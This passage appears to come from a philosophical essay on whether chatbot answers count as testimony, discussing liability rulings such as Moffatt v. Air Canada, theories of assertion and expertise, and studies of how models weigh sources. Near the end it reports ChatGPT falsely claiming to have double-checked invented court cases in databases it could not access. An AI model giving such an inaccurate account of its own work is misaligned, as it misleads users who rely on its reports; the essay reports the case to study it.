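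Nickel imagined a company whose automated system sold airline tickets without allowing for a recent price rise, and which then refused to honour the sales because they did not reflect its intentions. About a decade later, a real airline tried to disown what its chatbot had told a passenger. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, records that Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers after his grandmother died in November 2022. According to its reply, people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply also linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within the 90 days, but did not get the refund. An Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading, but pointed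 out the link.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It considered the chatbot just part of the website, and Air Canada responsible for everything on the site. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

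The result fits Lackey's treatment of bad spokespersons better than Ludwig's rule about disowning them, since the reply contradicted the airline's policy. But the tribunal compared the chatbot to a static web page, not to a spokesperson. Air Canada also gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so somebody at the company may have written the reply in advance. If so, the reply was the company's text, and the case shows little about models that compose new sentences.

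A German ruling deals more directly with training. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a case before the Higher Regional Court of Hamm about a chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a company run by two doctors. A consumer organisation complained that the chatbot falsely described the doctors as specialists in aesthetic medicine or in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The court prohibited those descriptions. It held the doctors, as managing directors, responsible for what the chatbot told people, regardless of the data used to train or ground it, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

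DLA Piper suggests that courts may in effect be making companies strictly liable for their chatbots, meaning liable even if they were not careless. In *Moffatt*, however, the tribunal relied on a failure to take reasonable care. The law firm knew of no similar decision in the United States as of June 2026. California has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That wording covers both developers and deployers, though either may still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable or how much of the fault was theirs.

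Section 230, a federal statute, raises the question of authorship more directly. Browning (2026) explains in *Libel by Chatbot?* that it prevents courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provides. Anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information counts as a provider. For a chatbot's answer, a court would have to decide whether the company had helped to create the answer or had only passed on what the source authors wrote.

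Besides assigning blame, rulings of this kind might help determine whom a chatbot speaks for. Nickel expected legal and institutional norms to partly determine when a computer speaks and for whom. If Ludwig is right that proxy assertion depends on a practice people accept, courts can help establish such a practice for chatbots.

### Why liability is not testimony

The statements in the Canadian and German cases were about the company itself or the people who ran it. An airline knows its refund rules better than any customer does, and if it misstates them, it can often honour what it said. A language model's developer has no such authority over the effects of alcohol, and may have no view about them.

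Lackey's own argument about spokespersons makes this difficulty worse. She says that a spokesperson's main duty is to state what best reflects the group's view, whatever she believes herself. The natural complaint about a bad spokesperson is therefore that she has misstated the group's view. But if ChatGPT gives a wrong answer about alcohol, people complain that the answer is false, and hardly anyone would complain that it misrepresents OpenAI's view on alcohol.

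A defender of this view could point to a heart charity's helpline. The charity's trustees may have no opinion about a caller's medicine, but the charity hires qualified nurses, trains them and vouches for their advice. A developer might vouch for its model in the same way. This is a good reply where a company offers its chatbot as a source of medical advice and accepts responsibility for what it tells people. Many companies offer much less, and warn users that the answers may contain mistakes.

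Such a warning does not settle the matter, since people who say "I may be wrong" still tell others things. A notice that the company stands behind none of the answers is stronger, because it withdraws the invitation to trust them. Lackey is wary of letting groups disclaim responsibility in this way, and she rejects an account on which Philip Morris could avoid it simply by objecting afterwards to its spokesperson's words. But a notice given before the answer may limit the chatbot's authority from the start. The tribunal in *Moffatt* did not decide this, because Air Canada relied on the terms of its tariff without providing a copy.

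Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that a company is responsible for its chatbot but not for many of the particular things it tells people. If a home assistant keeps wrongly reporting that the sun is shining, its owner may have grounds to complain about a defective product, but the manufacturer has not broken its word about the weather. Löhr's argument relies on an imagined assistant that keeps learning in its owner's home, beyond the manufacturer's control. It is less convincing for a model whose weights the developer fixed before release, and the tribunal in *Moffatt* held a company to one particular statement. Still, companies sometimes answer for a chatbot as a product. Browning describes how xAI apologised in July 2025 for the "horrific behavior" of its chatbot Grok, which had praised Hitler, and announced that it had reworked the system. The apology did not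 imply that xAI had asserted those things itself and was retracting them.

Courts can also hold a company liable for words that it did not itself assert. According to Browning, a German man won a defamation suit against Google after its autocomplete added "Scientology" and "fraud" to his name. Google had produced a damaging suggestion, but it had hardly told anybody that the man was a fraud. Such rulings serve other purposes, such as compensating victims and encouraging care. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) warn in *The Testimony Gap* that using AI could lead to people being held responsible for claims they have not asserted.

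*No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* points out that accepting responsibility for a claim, even willingly, does not make the claim well founded. Suppose an insurer promised to compensate anyone harmed by a chatbot's mistakes about alcohol. The insurer would be liable for the wrong answers, but it would not itself be telling readers anything about alcohol. If it had tested the chatbot thoroughly before setting its price, a low premium would be some evidence that the answers were usually right, but that evidence would come from the tests rather than from the promise to pay.

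## The views that the model itself testifies, or that nobody does

A company can be liable for a chatbot's answer about alcohol without having told anyone anything about alcohol. If neither the company nor the source authors told the reader that light drinking does not protect the heart, then either the model did or nobody did. Which is right depends mostly on what testifying requires, and the requirements philosophers have proposed are belief in what one says, an intention to inform, and responsibility for saying it.

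### Belief, intention and responsibility

Lackey's creationist teacher, Stella, seems to show that a testifier need not believe what she says, and perhaps a testifier need not mean to inform anyone either. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, points to another of Lackey's examples, the diaries of the poet Sylvia Plath, which were published after her death. Plath did not write them for the people who now read them, but those readers can still learn from them.

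Each of the two cases removes one requirement and keeps the others, so together they don't show that a machine with neither beliefs nor intentions can testify. Stella means to teach what she does not believe, and Plath presumably believed much of what she wrote, though she did not mean to inform her readers. Both are also people, and Lackey holds that testimony comes only from persons, because they have intentions, desires and motives that other sources of belief lack. (She uses "person" broadly enough to include some animals.) Her account of what testimony is therefore excludes a chatbot's answers, though her account of when a statement is worth believing may cover them.

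A more direct defence of model testimony is that models do have beliefs and intentions. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, assumes that current systems have no mental states, but cites Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever as philosophers who are optimistic that they do. If the optimists are right, a model may believe that light drinking does not protect the heart and intend the reader to learn this, and it could then be a testifier in the ordinary sense. But a model that gives one reader in five the opposite answer does not obviously believe either answer. It might be better described as fairly confident that light drinking gives no protection, but then the opposite answer misreports its view.

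*El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios producidos por IA* (Álvarez and Espinosa 2024) revives a different reason for doubt, which Bernard Williams gave in 1973. People can say what they don't believe without malfunctioning, but Williams thought that a machine whose output departed from its internal state had broken down. On his view, a machine could not be insincere, and so it could not be sincere either. This account fits chatbots badly, because a working chatbot may claim benefits that it denied a moment earlier if a user asks for a wine merchant's sales pitch. But writing a pitch on request is not lying, so the example does not show that a chatbot can be insincere.

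Álvarez and Espinosa rely more on Faulkner's distinction between two kinds of trust. A person can trust a speaker by predicting that the speaker will be accurate, as people trust a thermometer. Or a person can depend on the speaker and expect this dependence to move the speaker to tell the truth. Álvarez and Espinosa argue that testimony needs the second kind of trust, along with social norms for punishing people who abuse it. They therefore refuse to call a chatbot's outputs testimony, or even "quasi-testimony", a term other philosophers have proposed.

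Training can also penalise false answers, which may make a model accurate. But training happens before the reader asks anything, so this reader's dependence on the model is not what makes it accurate. On Faulkner's account, the reader can only predict that the answer will be right. A well-founded prediction, though, is already a reason to believe the answer.

### AI-testimony and models treated as testifiers

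Freiman accepts that machines lack intentions and cannot be held responsible or trusted in the way people can. But people form beliefs from chatbots' answers, and theories of testimony written for human speakers do not cover this. Freiman therefore proposes a separate concept, "AI-testimony", with three conditions. The output must state a claim or let the reader infer one. An AI must generate the claim and an algorithm must deliver it, with no other person directly involved. And receiving the output must feel similar to receiving the same claim from a human, though the degree of similarity can vary.

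The second condition excludes a defibrillator that plays a recorded instruction to attach the pads, because a person composed the instruction. It also excludes a phone that reads out a text message from the owner's brother, because the message is the brother's testimony. A virtual assistant met the condition when it looked up how many COVID-19 vaccine doses had been given worldwide and answered 2,414,347,324, because nobody had thought of that answer or decided to send it.

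Freiman then says that a person gains knowledge by AI-testimony if an output meets these conditions and the claim is true. This is too generous, because a chatbot's lucky guess about the heart would meet every condition. The definition should also require reliability, since an output can sound human without being reliable.

Bell objects that the category of AI-testimony may also exclude too much. Suppose a student asks several models for an essay on the collapse of the Soviet Union, picks the best one and submits it as her own. Her professor realises that a model wrote it but still learns something from it about Soviet media. The essay may not count as AI-testimony, because a person was directly involved in choosing it. Bell's broader complaint is that a new name does not help anyone decide when to believe a chatbot.

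Bell proposes treating the model as if it were a human testifier and asking what follows, without claiming that it is one. The method borrows from the philosopher Mary Hesse's account of analogies in science. The human and the machine must be alike in some observable ways, those similarities must explain the thing of interest in the human case, and no known difference may stop them from explaining it in the machine's case. A reader choosing between two cardiologists who disagree about alcohol would be helped by knowing their past accuracy, whether their field agrees with them and whether a wine company pays them. These facts bear on who is likely to be right, and similar facts about two chatbots should matter for the same reason.

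Bell discusses the philosopher Amber Ross, who uses human experts to work out when people may defer to an AI system that nobody can fully explain. Patients may defer to a specialist when they have not done the specialist's reasoning themselves, could not do it and cannot assess it. Applied literally to AI, the first condition would let people defer whenever no person or transparent program had done the machine's task, even if the task were so easy that they should do it themselves. Ross therefore requires that nobody has done the task at the scale at which the machine will work, and that transparent programs cannot do it in practice.

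Bell concedes that the method is little help with questions about how a model is built, such as whether training on human ratings makes its answers less trustworthy. The method also does not settle the dispute about testimony, since a person can usefully treat something as a testifier without thinking that it is one.

### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady defend the strongest version of the view that nobody testifies. Many philosophers think that machines create a "responsibility gap", in which a machine causes harm and no one is fairly to blame. Sparrow and Flenady argue that there must then be a "testimony gap" as well. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

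1. To assert something is to take responsibility for it, so only something that others can hold responsible can assert anything.
2. Nobody can hold a machine responsible for what it does.
3. Therefore a machine's output is not an assertion, and so it is not testimony.
4. An output that is not an assertion gives no one a reason to believe it, unless a person takes responsibility for it.
5. Therefore a chatbot's answer gives a reader a reason for belief only if some person vouches for it.

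The claim that asserting something means taking responsibility for it comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom. Someone who says that a coin is pure copper commits herself to saying that it conducts electricity and that it isn't aluminium, and she must give reasons to anyone who challenges her. Her actions should also fit her words. If a two-year-old strolls into a room, announces that the house is on fire and makes no move to save his favourite toy, he doesn't understand what he said.

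This account of assertion is plausible, but it requires less responsibility than Sparrow and Flenady need. They say that machines are not full moral agents. A seven-year-old isn't one either, but she can tell a firefighter that her brother is still upstairs, and he should act on it. She can answer for her claim in a more modest way, by explaining how she knows, taking it back if she was wrong, and losing some credibility if she often is. An asserter may need to be answerable only in this way, without being open to full moral blame.

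The next question is whether a machine can be answerable even in that sense. Sparrow and Flenady connect responsibility with remorse and punishment, and they think people can recognise remorse only in something with an expressive face or body. They ask what it would mean for something that looked like a filing cabinet to feel remorse. Their argument does not depend on this explanation, because many writers on AI ethics have other reasons for denying that machines are responsible. But most of those writers are also thinking about moral blame.

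A chatbot can give reasons for a claim and withdraw it under questioning. Sparrow and Flenady accept that ChatGPT could sometimes report that anything red is coloured and not green. They reply that it could not stop at a red light, or be held responsible for failing to stop. But driverless cars, which they mention elsewhere, do stop at red lights. Their reply therefore depends on the claim about responsibility, which is what they were trying to prove.

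A better reason to doubt that a chatbot is answerable is that its weights are usually fixed, so it may take back a claim about wine in one conversation and repeat it to the next reader, whereas the child will remember that she was wrong. A developer can make the correction last by retraining the model, but then the developer is the one answering for the mistake.

The weakest step is the claim that an output gives no reason for belief unless a person takes responsibility for it. Brandom imagines a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" when it sees something red. He regards the parrot as a measuring instrument but agrees that someone who knows how reliable it is can infer that something red is there. Sparrow and Flenady compare AI outputs to these squawks. They also accept that a person may observe over time that a machine tracks some fact and form beliefs on that basis, with the responsibility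 resting on that person. They add that someone can vouch for a machine without explaining how it works, since it may be enough that a person with a record of good judgment has observed it to be reliable.

If so, the reason for belief comes from the machine's track record. A person who vouches for the machine only reports that record, and a reader who had kept it herself would not need the report. But few readers can test a chatbot on cardiology, so most have to rely on people who have. Sparrow and Flenady are most persuasive here, because people who think they are trusting a machine are often trusting whoever tested, approved or recommended it.

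They also see a danger in having people vouch for an AI system's answers. A doctor who passes on a chatbot's wrong answer may say she got it from the machine, but that excuses her without justifying the answer. It may also be unfair to hold her responsible for a claim she could not have checked. The stakes are highest in war. Sparrow and Flenady note that if soldiers routinely attacked every target an AI system listed, the system would be no less troubling than one that fired the weapons itself, because no person would have judged whether the claims on the list were true.

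### Words with nobody behind them

In *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), an essay on the online forum LessWrong, TsviBT writes that people want writers to stake their reputations on what they assert, answer follow-up questions and keep thinking about the subject. TsviBT contrasts this with a model's sentence, which is "said by no one, to no one, for no reason".

The essay is aimed mainly at people who publish a model's text as if they had written it. TsviBT thinks this would be wrong even if models had minds, because the text would still not be the publisher's testimony. That objection does not apply when the reader knows that a chatbot is answering. But TsviBT also argues that no mind is investigating anything behind the text. A commenter replied that GPT-5 had written code and corrected itself during a benchmark task, and that a model asked about a niche topic will look up relevant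 information. TsviBT answered that investigation in the relevant sense produces interesting new concepts. The proofs OpenAI released in 2026 make it harder to claim that no investigation lies behind a model's text, although a model can prove an old conjecture without inventing a concept.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that a chatbot's words literally mean nothing. On widely held theories, words have meaning because speakers intend something by them, follow conventions that they could have broken, or stand in the right causal relation to the things they are talking about. Mallory thought that the chatbots of 2023 met none of these conditions. Yet people evidently learn from chatbots, and it would be odd if all these people were confused about what they were doing.

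Mallory proposes that users are engaged in make-believe. Someone who says that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot invites her listeners to imagine Italy as a boot. They don't believe that it is one, but they learn where Crotone is. Similarly, a user can imagine that a character called Siri has told her a film starts at eight, and come to believe that it really does.

Mallory's account gives a kinder interpretation of a famous story about ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was startled when his secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. He took this as a sign of how easily such programs produce delusions. Mallory points out that if she had believed she was talking to a new kind of intelligent being, she would probably have worried about switching it off at night. She was more likely playing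 along, as a person may cry at a play without thinking anyone has died, and wanted some privacy.

This explains how sensible people can talk to a language model without believing it is a person. It works less well when Mallory extends it to pocket calculators, arguing that their displays would otherwise be meaningless marks. A calculator's designers made those marks stand for numbers, much as clockmakers made the position of a hand stand for the hour. People can read either without imagining a speaker, and perhaps they can read English sentences on a screen the same way.

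Pretending that a chatbot is answering questions also doesn't settle whether to believe its answers. People can pretend that a Ouija board is answering their questions, but they shouldn't take its advice about their hearts. Mallory says that how far to trust a particular chatbot depends on factors such as its design and training data, and leaves that question to others.

### Instruments that speak in sentences

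A calculator is worth believing because, unlike a Ouija board, it reliably gives the right answers. This suggests a middle view, on which a chatbot's answer is something like an instrument reading rather than testimony or mere noise. The philosopher Ernest Sosa describes the outputs of any instrument as answers to questions. For example, someone who puts a thermometer in a room has in effect asked how warm the room is.

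Speech does not have to change this. Elizabeth Fricker (not Miranda Fricker, discussed in earlier sections) calls automated announcements at railway stations "fake testimony", but she holds that a traveller who learns that a machine makes them still has the same basis for believing them.

Freiman thinks that the comparison with instruments overlooks beliefs that come from sentences. Philosophers describe what people learn from instruments in terms of signs and indicators, such as the position of a needle. But when a car's navigation system outputs the sentence "Road 31 is closed", the driver believes that sentence. The belief comes from a sentence, as beliefs based on testimony do, but no human produced the sentence, so it also resembles a belief based on an instrument. Freiman had earlier proposed a third category for such beliefs, "technology-based belief".

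The category is accurate, but it is not obvious that sentences alone make the difference, since a thermometer that announced the temperature would still be a thermometer. The range of subjects that sentences can cover matters more. A fuel gauge measures one quantity, so a driver who has found it right when the tank was full and when it was nearly empty has good reason to trust it in between. A chatbot will answer questions about wine, tax law and medieval France, and its being right about one of these is little evidence that it is right about the others. Unlike a fuel gauge, it can also comment on its own answers, for instance by writing that it is confident or that it has checked, and a reader needs separate evidence that such comments are reliable.

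### Why the usual ways of judging a source fail

Magnus (2025) argues in *On trusting chatbots* that most of the methods people use to decide whether to believe an unfamiliar online source work badly on chatbots. One method is to judge by style. Someone who writes like a physicist probably knows some physics, because people tend to learn the language and the subject together. A language model can acquire the style without the knowledge, so its fluent answer about cardiac risk is not evidence of competence in cardiology.

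Another method, asking whether the claim itself is plausible, can still expose bad answers. In 2023, ChatGPT 3.5 gave Magnus an answer in which the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a view in the philosophy of science, was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader can see that this is wrong without knowing what the thesis is. But plausibility is a poor reason to accept an answer. People usually indicate when they are guessing, but Magnus thinks that a chatbot's tone of confidence or doubt is independent of whether it has any basis for the claim.

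A careful reader might test the chatbot on questions whose answers she already knows. This works with a human source because the source's knowledge is unlikely to end exactly where hers does. But ChatGPT could explain the argument from inductive risk well, a well-known topic closely related to the thesis, and then get the thesis itself badly wrong. Only a handful of papers use the thesis's name. Suppose a chatbot is right about 95 per cent of familiar questions but only half of obscure ones. A reader who tests it on ten familiar questions has a 91 per cent chance of seeing at least nine correct answers, and will learn nothing about the obscure ones. This is also a problem for Bell's method, since a good record may predict less about a chatbot than about a cardiologist.

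These examples are old, and newer models make fewer such mistakes, but the problem does not disappear as models improve. Magnus points out that a chatbot's accuracy varies with the subject and the wording of the question, and that companies keep changing their products. A reader would therefore learn little from a single percentage of true answers. She needs to know how often the version she is using is right on questions like hers.

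Magnus also argues that a chatbot can never be an authority because it has a model of what people say but no model of the world, and so is indifferent to truth. This argument has held up less well. Developers can reward models for results that pass a check, and a model has since written proofs that Lean's kernel accepted. Such training has made some of the model's outputs depend on what is true, whether or not the model cares about truth.

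Consulting several sources is still a good method, but Magnus asks why a reader who is going to consult better sources anyway should bother with the chatbot. One answer is that it may tell her what to look for. Álvarez and Espinosa mention a child with chronic pain who had seen 17 doctors and got an accurate diagnosis only after his mother entered his medical records into ChatGPT. A doctor can test a suggested diagnosis without taking the chatbot's word for it.

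### An expert that cannot be a testifier

DuVall disagrees with Magnus about authority and argues that a model can be a credible expert. The philosopher Alvin Goldman defines expertise as having a large stock of true beliefs in some field and the skill to apply them to new questions. DuVall thinks a model can meet this definition in one field, such as organic chemistry, without meeting it in another.

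DuVall collects eleven signs of credibility from the literature to test whether an outsider could recognise such an expert, and finds that a model could show eight. It can agree with the consensus in its field, win the approval of human experts, build up a good track record and teach. It can also qualify what it says outside its field, express uncertainty within it, stay consistent and distinguish between similar cases. It fails on freedom from bias, because it picks up biases from its training data, and on membership of the scientific community. DuVall discounts the remaining sign, skill in answering objections, because a model always produces a reply, so a quick one is not evidence of credibility.

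Yet DuVall also concludes that a model cannot be a credible "standard testifier", meaning an ordinary speaker whose word justifies belief. The combination is odd, like trusting a physicist about quantum mechanics but not about the weather outside. DuVall reaches it by applying three theories of testimony.

The reductionist theory comes from Elizabeth Fricker, who says that hearers should ask what best explains a speaker's statement. If a friend reports seeing a flying saucer, she may be joking, mistaken or right. DuVall argues that people can't explain a model's statements this way, because it has no tone of voice or body language and no obvious reason to lie or to tell the truth. But people reading an encyclopedia can't hear a voice or see gestures either, and they manage by considering how the publisher checks its articles.

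Some anti-reductionists presume that testimony can be trusted but ask hearers to stay alert for signs of trouble. DuVall suggests that a model always gives hearers a reason for doubt, because it produces its answers by choosing probable tokens. This argument comes close to the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner warn against. If a model has answered a certain kind of question correctly for years by choosing probable tokens, that process is no reason to expect it to get the next one wrong.

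The last theory, Lackey's, requires both positive reasons for trust and surroundings suitable for receiving reliable testimony. In her example, Marvin asks Alfred what town he is in, and Alfred truthfully says Smithville. Unknown to Marvin, everyone else in town would have lied, so Marvin was lucky to get a true answer. DuVall thinks chatbot users are in Marvin's position, and cites studies of models' errors on a wide range of topics.

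This may be true of someone who picks an unknown chatbot and asks it about an obscure subject, but it is much less likely to be true of someone who asks a well-tested model the kind of question it nearly always gets right. DuVall also uses two different standards. In the argument about experts, DuVall considers the best that a model could be, and defends this by saying that the thesis is about models in general and not about current products. In the argument about Lackey's theory, DuVall relies on the errors of actual models. If both arguments used the same standard, much of the conflict between expert and testifier would disappear.

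DuVall offers another explanation, that people care how a source reaches its conclusions as well as how often it is right. Suppose two laboratories have equally good records, but one does careful research while the other consults a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers. People would rightly trust the careful laboratory more, because the toy's good record could only be luck and there would be no reason to expect it to continue. The example therefore does not show that reliability is insufficient for trust. A model's training explains its record, so a reader has some reason to expect similar results on similar questions.

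### What the dispute changes for a reader

A commenter on *LLM-generated text is not testimony* compares two imaginary posts. One contains a 2,000-digit number that refutes the Collatz conjecture, a famous unproved claim in mathematics, and anyone can easily check that it does. The other contains Vietnam veterans' first-person accounts of human rights abuses. If a model turned out to have written both posts, the number would be just as valuable as before, but the accounts would be worthless.

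The alcohol answer falls between these cases. Most readers cannot verify it, but its value does not depend on anyone's personal experience. They need evidence that the system is usually right about such questions, whether the model is a testifier, an instrument or a character in a game. Even if the model did testify, Reid's presumption in favour of speakers would not replace that evidence, because Reid based it on human nature.

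The dispute matters much more when a chatbot appears to report something that it has done or experienced. If a friend says that red wine gives her palpitations, her word is evidence because she has felt them. The same sentence from a chatbot reports nobody's palpitations, however reliable the chatbot is about medicine. In 2023, a judge fined two American lawyers for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. As Magnus recounts, one of them had asked it whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had double-checked and found them in legal databases, to which it had no access. If a colleague had said the same thing, she would have been giving her word about what she had done, and the lawyer could reasonably have relied on it. With a chatbot, he needed a record of the search or, better, the decisions themselves.

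## Whether an answer inherits the reliability of its sources

A reader who cannot test a chatbot on cardiology might still have good reason to believe its answer about alcohol, because competent people wrote the texts it learned from. People trust encyclopedias partly for this reason. It matters most to anyone who thinks the source authors testify through the model. It would also help someone who regards the model as an instrument, since good sources would explain why its readings are accurate. But the reason is good only if the steps between the authors and the answer preserve what made the authors' work reliable.

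### Inherited and live correction

Scientific writing is reliable largely because people keep correcting it. In *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Brett Reynolds distinguishes two ways correction can affect a model's answer. A model inherits past corrections when they shaped its training text. For example, some early studies of drinking counted people who had quit because of illness as non-drinkers, which made light drinkers look healthy by comparison. Researchers noticed the error and published better analyses, and a model that learned from those analyses benefits from the correction. Correction is live when the system that produces the answer can detect a new error and change the answer because of it.

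Training on human writing does not guarantee even inherited reliability. Propagandists also revise their work, as Reynolds points out, but they revise it to persuade, and a model can learn just as much from their texts. An answer inherits reliability only if the writers corrected their claims against the facts and the effects of those corrections survive when developers select the data and train the model.

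Live correction requires more. New information about the subject must reach the system, which must be able to detect when that information conflicts with its answer. This check must not repeat the original error, and it must be specific enough to show what needs changing. The answer must then improve in time to be useful. For example, if a thermometer has an independent monitor that raises correct alarms, its readings still go uncorrected when everyone ignores them.

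Suppose the analysts who pooled the 107 studies of drinking find an arithmetic mistake next month and publish a corrected result. A model that answers from memory cannot use the correction. Even if one user points out the mistake, the model will give the next user the old figure.

A system with retrieval can find the correction and use it in its answer. But Reynolds warns that retrieval may not help. The search index may be out of date, or the system may split a page and keep the wrong half, or it may pick a page that resembles the question without answering it.

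A system that can run programs could pool the studies again and find the arithmetic mistake. This check is fairly independent, because the result of the calculation does not depend on what the model remembers. But it would not reveal that the studies had compared the wrong groups of people, since the program would only recalculate from the flawed figures.

Training with checked results falls between the two kinds. During training, a proof checker or a set of software tests grades the model's attempts and so corrects its errors as they occur. The model keeps the benefit after training ends, but the checker no longer grades its answers. A model that learned arithmetic this way may calculate very well and still have no way to check whether today's figures are right.

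Reynolds's account yields testable predictions. For instance, retrieval should help with medical questions that published guidelines answer, but not with questions that require measuring a particular patient. So far Reynolds has tried the proposed analysis only on simulated data, which cannot confirm such predictions. The account also leaves open what happens when the model is given both the old analysis and the correction. The answer will then be reliable only if the model gives more weight to the better source.

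### Labelling the training text

Training a model to predict text does not require it to keep track of who wrote what, but developers can add that information to the text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes an early example from 2019, when the developers of a model called CTRL put codes such as the source's web domain before each document.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how labeling useful training text affects how much a model learns from it. They trained models from scratch on short biographies of invented people and estimated how much factual information the models stored. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, the models' capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20, even though each useful fact appeared 100 times. The researchers then put a special marker before every useful text, much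 as a developer might put "wikipedia.org" before every paragraph from Wikipedia. The loss shrank to a factor of two, although nothing in the training identified the marker as a sign of quality.

Researchers have since tried labels on real web text, with more modest results. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained on 60 billion tokens labelled with web addresses did as well as one trained on 100 billion unlabelled tokens, but that labels for quality and topic made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that fine-grained quality scores did work as well as addresses, but that combining the two brought no further gain. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that labels made models worse at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt.

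These results concern how much models learn and how fast. A model that stores an encyclopedia's facts more efficiently contains more information, but its answers may not follow the encyclopedia when a forum post contradicts it.

### Do models give more weight to better sources?

In 2024, models seemed to respond very little to the usual signs of a good source. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected questions on which real web pages disagree, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave models one passage supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and counted how often the answer followed each. Adding scientific references or a more neutral tone to a passage made no difference or made models less likely to follow it. Adding an opening sentence to say that the text was about the question made models considerably more likely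 to follow it, although the sentence supplied no evidence.

Wan and colleagues did not show the models the passages' web addresses or dates, so they tested the effect of how a passage was written, not who had published it. Later researchers named the sources and found large effects. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) showed 13 open models pairs of contradictory tables about invented people, buildings and events, each attributed to an invented source. Eleven of the models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. But showing a social media user's table twice made all the models more likely to favour it, raising the average probability by 30 percentage points, even though the second copy came from the same user.

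The word "expert" also has a strong effect. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) asked four models 900 yes-or-no questions and told them that a group of experts, friends or other language models had all given a certain answer. The group was right half the time. When nine experts agreed on a wrong answer to a reading comprehension question, the models gave that answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent when the group was other language models. Without advice, they got 10 to 12 per cent of these questions wrong. On moral questions, they followed the experts' wrong answers 64 per cent of the time. Friends had about as much influence as other language models.

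In another experiment, a human expert and a language model gave opposite answers. The models being tested rarely changed their original answers, but when they did on the reading questions, they moved towards the expert 91 per cent of the time. When a friend replaced the expert, they moved towards the friend 40 per cent of the time.

This does not show that the models were wrong to follow experts. They had no evidence that these experts were right only half the time, and a person with no other information would also take nine experts seriously. But Bajaj and Tiganj supplied only the label, without credentials or reasons, and anyone can write "experts agree" on a web page.

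Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested whether models distinguish real sources by how reliable they are. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what percentage of Americans viewed God as a judge in 1973. They then told the model that a particular news site had given another figure, and asked again. The 132 sites had reliability scores that combined several existing ratings. The figure was either the true one or a third, a half, twice or three times as large. Across nearly 670,000 trials, the researchers compared how far a model changed its answer with how reliable the site was and how much the claim would have helped. They defined the help as

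$$I = |P_1 - T| - |C - T|$$

where $P_1$ is the model's original answer, *T* the truth and *C* the site's claim. If the truth is 40 per cent and the model first answered 50, a claim of 40 would help by 10 points, while a claim of 80 would do 30 points of harm. The table gives results for five of the models. In the columns about larger changes, a model that ignored the difference would score about 50 per cent.

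| | Larger change for the more reliable site | Larger change for the more helpful claim | Kept an answer that was already right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51% | 48% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51% | 40% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% | 51% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 51% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 51% | 55% | 92% |

Newer and larger models were generally better at judging claims, but no better at distinguishing reliable sites from unreliable ones. Overall, the size of the change correlated only weakly with the site's reliability (0.03) and its popularity (0.07).

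Ashkinaze and colleagues also report that models moved from a wrong answer to a worse one slightly more often than to a better one. This result is weak evidence about ordinary searches, because four out of five claims in the experiment were false by design. The models' insensitivity to a source's reliability is harder to dismiss, because it persisted in two models even when the researchers told them that a web search had confirmed that the site gave the figure attributed to it.

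Part of the trouble is that models don't fully use their own assessments of sources when they answer. When the researchers told models to rate each site before answering again, the ratings correlated at 0.41 with the sites' actual scores, and the changes in the models' answers correlated at 0.46 with those ratings. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) had found a similar gap. The models it tested could correctly state which sources were better, and had instructions to ignore untrustworthy ones. Yet when the only relevant document was fan fiction or an unsigned rant, every model repeated its claims more than a third of the time, and most did so almost always. They did much better when a reliable document contradicted the bad one, especially if they reasoned before answering.

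Models can also use a source's track record if someone supplies it. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) gave six models a log of two villagers' river forecasts over 20 weeks. One villager was right in 18 weeks and the other in 10. If both outcomes were equally likely beforehand, the better villager's forecast should be about 90 per cent likely to be right and the other's about 50 per cent, a difference of 40 points. The difference in the models' answers ranged from 16 to 41 points.

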